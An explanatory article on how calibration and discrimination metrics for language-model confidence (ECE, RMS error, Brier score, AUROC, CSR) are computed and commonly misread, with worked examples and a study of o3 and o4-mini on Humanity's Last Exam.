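# Common misreadings of calibration and probabilistic metrics in language model evaluations

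## What do calibration metrics measure, and where does a model's confidence come from?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events then happen. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and if the days given a 10% or 70% chance match in the same way. Assessing calibration requires many forecasts, because a single day with a 30% chance of rain can turn out rainy or dry.

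Researchers apply the same test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model answers a set of questions with known solutions, and each answer comes with a confidence: a number between 0 and 1 offered as the probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated on those questions if, among the answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

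The vertical bar means "given that". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) stated the condition in this form for networks that classify images and documents. It gave the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The probability in the formula is taken over a population of questions, so calibration depends on both the model's confidences and that population, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes. A model that is well calibrated on school chemistry may be poorly calibrated on tax law.

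Research on language models now evaluates confidence mainly by calibration, and some benchmarks report calibration error alongside accuracy. Readers use these figures to judge whether a model can identify the limits of its knowledge, whether it is honest, and whether it is safe to rely on. How far the figures can support these judgments depends on how they are calculated and where the model's confidence comes from.

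### Three sources of confidence

Unlike a weather forecaster, who states a probability, a language model produces text, so the researcher has to decide what counts as its confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods and sorts them into three families, which correspond to token confidence, stated confidence and sampled agreement. All three can be applied to the same question. Suppose a model is asked "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" and correctly answers "1869". The probabilities below are invented.

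Token confidence comes from the probabilities a language model uses to generate its answer. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose "1869" consists of the tokens "18" and "69", and the model gives "18" a probability of 0.90 and "69" a probability of 0.60 once "18" is in place. The whole answer then has probability 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Such products shrink as answers grow longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which for two tokens is the square root of the product: √0.54 ≈ 0.73. Kim and Kang (2026) define their token score this way in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

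Token probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks the model about its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats this as the distinguishing feature of token confidence, since every other signal has to be requested or interpreted. Strictly, though, a token probability is the probability that the model writes a particular token after a particular text. If a model is just as likely to write "in November 1869" as another correct phrasing, it divides its probability between them, so each phrasing has a lower probability even if the model has no doubt about the year.

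Stated confidence, which research papers call verbalized confidence, is a number the model writes when asked. Kim and Kang prompted for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. For the Suez question, the model might write "1869" and then "0.95". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model the question and its own finished response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides by 100. In both procedures, the model generates its confidence as text, token by token, just as it generates the answer.

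For models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, it matters when the confidence is requested. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after the answer. Before the reasoning, the model has only the question, so the sensible target is the share of attempts at the Suez question that would succeed. After the answer, the target is whether that particular answer, "1869", is correct. If the model answers correctly in seven attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence beforehand is 0.7, while the ideal confidence afterwards is 1 on the seven correct attempts and 0 on the other three.

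Sampled agreement estimates confidence by asking the model the same question several times. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ between runs. Suppose the model answers the Suez question ten times, and seven runs give 1869, two give 1859 (the year digging began) and one gives 1867. The confidence in "1869" is the share of runs that agree on it, 0.7. This method takes ten runs instead of one, and it requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for a year and harder for a paragraph.

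Some methods fall between these families. In P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "true". This is the probability of a verdict on the answer, rather than of the words in the answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* groups P(True) with the self-verbalized methods, while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* lists it separately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count behavior, such as hedging or declining to answer, as a signal that users interpret as confidence, though it isn't numerical.

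The correct Suez answer has now received confidences of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.70, and none of them is a measurement error. Calibration metrics can be computed with any of the three. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense emphasize, the standard metrics need only two inputs per answer, a confidence and a label for whether the answer was correct, usually 1 or 0. They use no other information about the model, the question or the reasoning. The Suez answer therefore enters the calculation as (0.95, 1) with stated confidence and as (0.70, 1) with sampled agreement.

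The task determines how an answer is labeled correct. The answer may have to match a reference, pass a program's tests, or be a mathematical result that can be verified. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prompted each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then used OpenAI's o3-mini model to judge whether the answer matched the reference. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 challenges in theoretical computer science, the answer is an entire proof. The model reports its confidence while it writes the proof, and the label records whether a verifier accepted the result. Essays and other open-ended text are harder to label, because many responses may be acceptable and researchers have not settled what should count as correct.

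### From answers to a calibration error

Suppose Model A answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, 45 of them correct, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, 22 of them correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 45/60 = 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 22/40 = 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.78 (mean) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67/100 = 0.67 | 0.11 |

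The mean confidence in the last row is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.78. This is higher than the accuracy of 0.67, so Model A is overconfident overall. It is also overconfident at each of its two confidence levels.

A real model's confidences rarely take only two values. A model may give one answer a confidence of 0.83 and two answers 0.84, which is too few to estimate accuracy at either value. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, then computed each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. With ten such intervals, all of Model A's answers fall into two bins.

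A reliability diagram plots these bins. The horizontal axis shows confidence, the vertical axis shows accuracy, and each non-empty bin appears as a point or a bar. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A has the points (0.9, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.55), which lie 0.15 and 0.05 below the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. Guo and colleagues warned about this and printed histograms of the confidences above their own diagrams.

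The underlying comparison predates modern neural networks. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, sorted 85 of the Bureau's rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability and compared each band with the proportion of cases in which it rained. The bands covered 0 to 1, but the observed proportions ranged only from 0.07 to 0.50. Brier concluded that the forecasts carried information and that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

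Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, in which each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers it holds:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of all answers, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the accuracy in that bin and confₖ its mean confidence; Σₖ means a sum over the bins. For Model A:

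ECE = 0.60 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.090 + 0.020 = 0.11

This ECE equals the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy only because both bins err in the same direction. If 30 of the 40 answers at confidence 0.6 had been correct, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.15. The overall gap would have shrunk to 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03, because the two bins' errors would have nearly offset each other, but the ECE would have risen to 0.15. The ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so errors in different bins can't cancel.

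Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced this binned estimate to machine learning in 2015, and Guo and colleagues made it their main measure two years later. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, attribute the idea of averaging the gap to 1997 work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. Guo and colleagues also reported the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which for Model A is 0.15.

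RMS calibration error ("root mean square") starts from the same gaps but squares them before averaging, and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

For Model A, the squared gaps are 0.15² = 0.0225 and 0.05² = 0.0025. Their weighted average is 0.60 × 0.0225 + 0.40 × 0.0025 = 0.0135 + 0.0010 = 0.0145, and the square root of that is 0.120. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. On the same bins, the RMS figure is never lower than the ECE, and the two are equal only when all the gaps are the same size.

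*AugMix* (2019), a paper on the robustness of image classifiers, used this formula, and *Humanity's Last Exam* made it familiar in language model evaluation. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports it as a percentage, so Model A's 0.120 would appear as 12. Papers also choose bins differently, which can change the result. *AugMix* ordered its predictions by confidence and put 100 in each bin, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* describes 20 bins of equal width.

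### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each answer's confidence cᵢ directly with its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, complete certainty in answers that are all wrong earns 1, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer earns 0.25 whatever happens. Model A's answers fall into four groups:

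- 45 correct answers at 0.9 contribute 45 × (0.9 − 1)² = 45 × 0.01 = 0.45.
- 15 wrong answers at 0.9 contribute 15 × (0.9 − 0)² = 15 × 0.81 = 12.15.
- 22 correct answers at 0.6 contribute 22 × (0.6 − 1)² = 22 × 0.16 = 3.52.
- 18 wrong answers at 0.6 contribute 18 × (0.6 − 0)² = 18 × 0.36 = 6.48.

The squared errors sum to 22.60, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.226. More than half of that comes from the 15 confident mistakes. The score depends on both calibration and how well the confidences separate correct answers from wrong ones, and it can be split mathematically into parts that reflect the two.

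Brier's original version added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The ten forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19, which is 0.095 on the scale commonly used today. Under earlier scoring systems, forecasters could gain by what he called "hedging" or "playing the system", so he wanted a score that gave them no reason to misstate what they thought.

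Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. Someone who believes that an answer is correct with probability q, and reports r, expects a score of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². This simplifies to (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when r = q. With a belief of 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.33 for a report of 0.9. ECE is not proper, because it pools answers before comparing them with outcomes, and the reports determine which answers are pooled together. Take two independent answers that are correct with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.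 Honest reports put them in separate bins, where each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the expected ECE is 0.48. A report of 0.5 for both puts them in one bin. The ECE is then zero if exactly one answer is correct, which happens with probability 0.52, and 0.5 otherwise, so hiding the difference between the answers halves the expected ECE to 0.24. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the advantage persists with more data. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and each distinct report forms its own group, honest reports have an ECE of at least 1/3 however large the sample, while the ECE of a constant 0.5 shrinks toward zero.

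A calibration measure can avoid this defect when all the forecasts are evaluated together. Hartline and colleagues constructed one that does. It splits the confidence scale in two at a random point, compares the sum of the confidences with the number of correct answers on each side, squares the differences and averages over all possible splits. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, no measure can be exactly truthful and also tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

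### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a plainer description. Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

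AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong answer, and 0.5 is what random confidences would give on average.

Model A has 67 correct and 33 wrong answers, which make 67 × 33 = 2,211 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence when it comes from the 0.9 group and the wrong answer from the 0.6 group, in 45 × 18 = 810 pairs. Both answers have confidence 0.9 in 45 × 15 = 675 pairs and both have 0.6 in 22 × 18 = 396, so 1,071 pairs are ties. In the remaining 22 × 15 = 330 pairs the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Therefore:

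AUROC = (810 + ½ × 1,071) / 2,211 = 1,345.5 / 2,211 = 0.609

Nearly half the pairs are ties because Model A uses only two levels of confidence, and these ties keep its AUROC close to 0.5. Changing the values of the two levels doesn't affect AUROC as long as their order stays the same. If Model A gave 0.75 instead of 0.9 and 0.55 instead of 0.6, its ECE and RMS calibration error would both fall to zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.609.

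## Does a low calibration error mean the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

No, a model can have a calibration error of zero while giving every answer the same confidence, so its confidence gives no hint about which answers are wrong. Model A, for example, answered 67 of 100 questions correctly. Replacing all its confidences with 0.67 puts the 100 answers in one bin, whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.67, so the ECE falls from 0.11 to 0. The AUROC also falls, from 0.609 to 0.5, because each of the 2,211 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer is now a tie.

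This zero does not depend on the choice of bins. Of the answers with confidence 0.67, 67% are correct, as the definition of calibration requires. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constant predictor of this kind to show that a calibrated classifier need not be accurate. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) note in *Beyond ECE* that a flat confidence equal to the accuracy has an ECE of 0 for any number of bins, and call such confidences "completely uninformative".

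A constant predictor has a low ECE only if its constant is close to the model's overall accuracy on the test. If Model A kept its constant confidence of 0.67 on a harder test and got 30% of the answers right, its ECE would be 0.37. A low ECE may therefore show only that a model's average confidence matches its accuracy on a particular set of questions.

### Level and order

A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse, because calibration depends on the level of its confidences and discrimination depends on their order. Suppose Model B also answers 67 of 100 questions correctly, and gives 0.99 confidence to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1. With ten equal-width bins, however, all its answers fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.977 and the accuracy is 0.67, so its ECE is 0.307, nearly three times Model A's. Someone who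 takes Model B's confidences literally would expect two or three mistakes instead of 33, but could identify all 33 after learning that the model gives 0.95 only to wrong answers.

Miscalibration of this kind is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough labeled answers, a researcher can replace Model B's 0.99 with 1 and its 0.95 with 0. A common recalibration method is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In a classifier with two classes, this preserves the order of the confidences and therefore the AUROC. Lowering a model's ECE this way does not make it better at separating its correct answers from its mistakes.

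A real model can also have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects from physics to law. It measured token confidence, stated confidence and a score that a separate language model assigned based on hedging words such as "probably". The models' rankings by ECE and by AUROC were only weakly related, and nearly unrelated for the hedging score.

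The two measures can still improve together. Tao and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models generally had both lower ECE and higher AUROC. They also found a case in which a high AUROC was little evidence that a model could assess its own answers. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of uncertainty, and the judging model tended to score such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses were wrong, so the hedging score separated correct answers from wrong ones well by detecting badly formed responses.

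Researchers sometimes make the opposite mistake and report poor discrimination as poor calibration. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* correlated models' reported confidence with whether their answers were correct. For ChatGPT-5 the correlation was −0.090, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.400), and the study described this as a sign of "poor self-calibration". But this correlation measures discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on correct answers. If ChatGPT-5's confidence had always been close to its overall accuracy, it would have been well calibrated even with no correlation.

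### The o3 and o4-mini case

The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tells the model to write an explanation, a short final answer and "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". If a response has no confidence score, the judging model records 100%. The questions are hard by design, because contributors could submit only those that several leading models had failed.

In the January 2025 preprint, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an RMS calibration error above 80%. Phan and colleagues called this combination "indicative of hallucination", meaning that the models made up answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that the metric measures only how poorly a model estimates, after answering, the probability that its answer is correct. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions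 to assess AI capabilities* (2026), omits the phrase from the caption of its results table and from its discussion of calibration.

Scale AI, which created HLE with the Center for AI Safety, wrote on its HLE leaderboard that a well-calibrated model should have an average confidence similar to its accuracy. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the constant predictor also meets it. The distinction became important in April 2025, when two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, had much lower calibration errors than earlier models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also written by researchers at Scale AI, examined whether the new models really were better calibrated.

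They kept each model's answers, replaced its stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100, and recomputed the calibration error. The table gives their results in percent, with the difference between mean confidence and accuracy added in the fourth column.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
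| o3 (high) | 20.3 | 55 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1 | 77 | 59 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (high, text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 83 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 45 |

o3's error of 34% looks far better than o1's 83%, but random numbers attached to o3's answers scored 36%, and the difference between 34% and 36% was not statistically significant. The other three models did significantly worse than random numbers. The random baseline itself varies with accuracy. Random confidences average 50%, which is closer to o3's accuracy of 20.3% than to o1's 8.0%.

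The table also shows where o3's improvement came from. Each model's calibration error is close to the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy (slightly below it, because of a detail in the scoring code). Between o1 and o3, that difference shrank by about 50 percentage points, of which 38 came from lower stated confidence and 12 from higher accuracy. Han and colleagues point out that most leading models scored low on HLE, so stating lower confidence is enough to reduce the error. If o3 had stated 20% confidence on every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero.

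The random baseline shows that o3's low error is not evidence of discrimination, but it does not rule discrimination out. A model with o3's accuracy that stated 95% on every correct answer and 45% on every wrong one would have a mean confidence of 55%, the same as o3's, and an AUROC of 1. Yet its RMS calibration error would be √(0.203 × 0.05² + 0.797 × 0.45²) = 0.40, no better than o3's.

The reliability diagram gives more direct evidence: Han and colleagues sorted o3's answers into ten bins and saw "no strong visual correlation between accuracy and confidence in each bin". They did not report an AUROC, which would have measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is also unusually hard to find on HLE. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes some of the correct answers to chance, since models sometimes guess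 right on questions they usually fail, and confidence can hardly identify a lucky guess in advance.

Han and colleagues then ran the same procedure on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems on which all four models were 96% to 97% accurate. o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence on nearly every answer and had a calibration error of 4%. Their error was low because this nearly constant confidence happened to be close to their accuracy. They behaved almost the same way on HLE, where their errors were 83% and 80%. On GSM8K, o4-mini had a mean confidence of 99% and an error of 3%, while o3 had an error of 24% because its mean confidence was only 84%.

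A small change to the prompt reduced o3's calibration error further. Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence score as well as their answer. o3 did not supply the explanation, but it stopped reporting confidences between 0% and 50%, and its mean confidence rose to 90%. Its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although its accuracy barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.9%.

All four models did state lower confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, and Han and colleagues concluded that the models "are not completely uncalibrated". o3's mean confidence fell from 84% on GSM8K to 55% on HLE, and o1's from 100% to 93%, but their accuracy fell much further, by 76 and 88 percentage points. The models' confidence therefore carried some information about which test was harder, even though o3's was little help in identifying which of its HLE answers were correct. Han and colleagues caution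 that they used a fixed prompt and had no test of intermediate difficulty.

On HLE, GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, but its confidences were worse calibrated than random numbers would have been. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-5 has an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. The error from random confidence falls as accuracy rises toward 50%, so for GPT-5 it should be below the 36% for o3. The main plot in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison, with dashed lines for the scores of calibrated random baselines. In that benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than the random baseline in every category of question.

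### Errors that cancel within a bin

A single calibration error for a whole test can also hide large errors on parts of it. Errors in different bins can't cancel in the ECE, but errors within one bin can. Suppose a model answers 50 chemistry questions and 50 law questions, all at confidence 0.80:

| Subject | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
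| Law | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.16 in each subject but 0 for the whole test. A lawyer who relies on the stated confidence of 0.80 expects ten mistakes in 50 answers and gets 18. Only separate results for the two subjects would reveal the problem, because all the answers have the same confidence and narrower bins would still group them together. The constant predictor is the extreme case of this cancellation, as it is underconfident on every correct answer and overconfident on every wrong one.

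Real models can be overconfident on some material and underconfident on other material. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, which suggests general overconfidence. But they were consistently underconfident on two of the question sets, SciQ and SAT-EN. Pooling these easier questions with harder ones cancels some of the errors at confidence levels that the two groups share.

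*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests models on deciding whether a text is harmful, and reports a large difference in calibration between harmful and harmless texts. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE, computed from token confidence, was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, which it often flagged by mistake. Its ECE on the whole test was 0.368, which is far from both. Someone who chose a moderator by overall ECE alone would have picked OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest of the ranked models (0.127) but missed the largest share of harmful texts.

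Some of this difference would appear even in a calibrated model, because *Safety-Flag* groups the texts by their true label. A moderator that calls every text harmful with confidence 0.5 is perfectly calibrated overall on a test where half the texts are harmful. But it is always right on the harmful texts and always wrong on the harmless ones, so its ECE is 0.5 in both groups. Users do not know the true label in advance, so they cannot expect confidence to match accuracy within each label. They do know whether they are asking about chemistry or law, so a difference between subjects is a more practical warning.

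### A few confident errors among many correct answers

High accuracy can hide overconfidence on the remaining errors. For example, a classifier might have to decide which of a hundred topics fit a news story. If three fit, the other 97 decisions are "no", and most of those are easy. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) points out that this majority of negative predictions lowers the ECE, and proposes a version of the metric that avoids the problem.

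*When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of masking in ordinary text classification. It compared fine-tuned language models with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method known for good calibration. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident. Even so, they sometimes appeared better calibrated than logistic regression on ECE and the Brier score, because their many correct predictions outweighed their errors in the average.

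Invented figures for 1,000 texts show how this can happen. The language model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. Logistic regression gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 546 of them are correct. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.65, and 244 of them are correct.

| | Language model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 970 | 790 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 210 |
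| ECE | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The language model has half the ECE of logistic regression and a better Brier score (0.030 against 0.146), but its confidence is useless for finding its 30 errors. Such comparisons also mix calibration with accuracy, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* argues.

Fonseca and colleagues propose a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and wrong predictions within each confidence bin. On this score, the language models were substantially worse than the usual metrics had suggested. But because the score gives errors extra weight, it partly rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Calibration alone does not require low confidence on wrong answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.97 and 30 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, even though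 its confidence in each wrong answer was 0.97.

The invented language model is also miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. A confidence of 0.99 implies ten errors in 1,000 answers, but the model made 30. ECE records this as a gap of 0.02, the same as for a model with a confidence of 0.52 and an accuracy of 0.50. Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue for judging a gap relative to the error rate that the confidence implies. At a confidence of 0.55, a gap of 0.05 means an error rate of 50% instead of the implied 45%. At 0.95, the same gap means an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, or twice as many errors as implied.

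Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio (CSR), uses only the wrong answers:

CSR = (1 / N) × Σ 1 / (1 − cᵢ), summed over the wrong answers

A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 adds 1 / 0.01 = 100 to the sum, because a calibrated model should make one such error in every 100 answers at that confidence. A calibrated model has a CSR of 1 on average, and a higher value indicates overconfidence on the errors. The invented language model has a CSR of 30 × 100 / 1,000 = 3, so a calibrated model would need three times as many answers to produce these errors. Logistic regression has a CSR of (54 / 0.05 + 156 / 0.35) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5, so the two models' ranking by CSR is the reverse of their ranking by ECE.

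A model can have a very low ECE and an arbitrarily high CSR. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.999999 and one is wrong. Its ECE is just under 0.001, but it made one error in a thousand when its confidence implied one in a million, and its CSR is 1,000. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove more generally that for any set of N answers with at least one error, some choice of confidences keeps the ECE below 1/N while the CSR exceeds any chosen value.

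They also tested standard recalibration methods on 15 classification datasets, using XGBoost, a decision-tree method, rather than language models. They counted a set of confidences as risky if its CSR exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation. The original confidences were risky on six datasets. After isotonic regression, which maps confidences to a rising series of steps fitted to labeled data, they were risky on 11. After Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, they were risky on three. Isotonic regression can assign a confidence of exactly 1 when all the labeled examples in its highest step belong to one class, so a single later mistake there carries an enormous penalty.

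In simulations with perfect calibration, the same threshold raised a false alarm in about 10% of trials, so one or two risky datasets out of 15 would be unremarkable. The CSR is also very sensitive to confidences near 1, as Martin-Maroto and colleagues acknowledge. It does not measure discrimination, since the constant predictor gets a perfect 1. They therefore pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of all confidence that went to correct answers. For Model A this is 53.7 / 78 = 0.688, barely above its ordinary accuracy of 0.67, and for the constant predictor it is exactly 0.67.

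### When the level of confidence matters

Calibration still matters because many decisions depend on the probability itself. With only a ranking, a user knows which answers to check first, but not when to stop checking. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this case from decision theory. It favors measures that assess the probabilities, such as the Brier score, when the threshold for action is uncertain and the frequency of the outcome varies. In its review of papers from major machine learning conferences, most evaluations relied on accuracy and AUROC instead.

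Suppose checking an answer costs $10 and always catches a mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs $100. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 10%, meaning confidence is below 0.9. Model B's confidence in its wrong answers is 0.95, so a user who trusts it checks nothing and loses $3,300 on the 33 mistakes, despite the perfect AUROC. With the constant confidence of 0.67, the user checks all 100 answers and pays $1,000. Recalibrating Model B so that its confidence is 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones lets the user check only the 33 wrong answers and pay $330.

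## Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

The Brier score often appears in lists of calibration metrics, and many descriptions equate a low score with good calibration. *ConfidenceBench*, which ranks 15 language models by Brier score, states, "Lower values indicate better calibration". *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the same interpretation. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, although it adds that the score also reflects accuracy.

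A model can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated, as in this example with two hypothetical models. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 1. Each wrong answer contributes a squared error of 1, so its Brier score is 0.05, and its ECE is also 0.05. The second is right 67% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.67, so its ECE is 0, but its Brier score is 0.67 × 0.33² + 0.33 × 0.67² = 0.221. The first model's Brier score is less than a quarter of the second's, although its calibration is worse.

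A very low Brier score limits how badly calibrated a model can be, because the ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. A score of 0.0025 therefore guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05. But a score of 0.05 only guarantees an ECE of at most about 0.22, and a model with a high Brier score can still be perfectly calibrated.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score combines three quantities, only one of which measures calibration. His derivation was long, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short one. Put all answers with the same confidence into one group. Group k has nₖ of the N answers, confidence confₖ and accuracy accₖ. Its correct answers each have a squared error of (1 − confₖ)², and its wrong answers each have confₖ², so the group's average is:

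accₖ(1 − confₖ)² + (1 − accₖ)confₖ² = confₖ² − 2 accₖ confₖ + accₖ

Adding and subtracting accₖ² turns this into:

(confₖ − accₖ)² + accₖ(1 − accₖ)

The first part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the error that would remain if the confidence matched the group's accuracy exactly. Averaged over all groups, the second part equals acc(1 − acc), where acc is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the groups' accuracies. Therefore:

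Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(accₖ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration term, and it equals the square of the RMS calibration error on the same groups. Its name is confusing because 0 is the best value and a high value indicates poor calibration. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are correct, and falls to 0 when all or none are.

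For Model A, whose accuracy was 0.75 at confidence 0.9 and 0.55 at confidence 0.6, the terms are:

- Reliability: 0.60 × 0.15² + 0.40 × 0.05² = 0.0145
- Resolution: 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.67)² + 0.40 × (0.55 − 0.67)² = 0.0096
- Uncertainty: 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.2211

The three terms combine to 0.0145 − 0.0096 + 0.2211 = 0.2260, which matches the Brier score calculated earlier from the individual answers. The table compares Model A's confidences with two alternatives for the same 100 answers.

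| Confidences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's own, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.0145 | 0.0096 | 0.2211 | 0.2260 |
| Constant 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 | 0.2211 |
| Model A's, corrected to 0.75 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.2211 | 0.2115 |

The uninformative constant scores better than Model A's own confidences. Model A separates its answers into a better and a worse group, but its overconfidence worsens the score more than this separation improves it. Correcting the two confidence levels removes the penalty for overconfidence while keeping the benefit of the separation.

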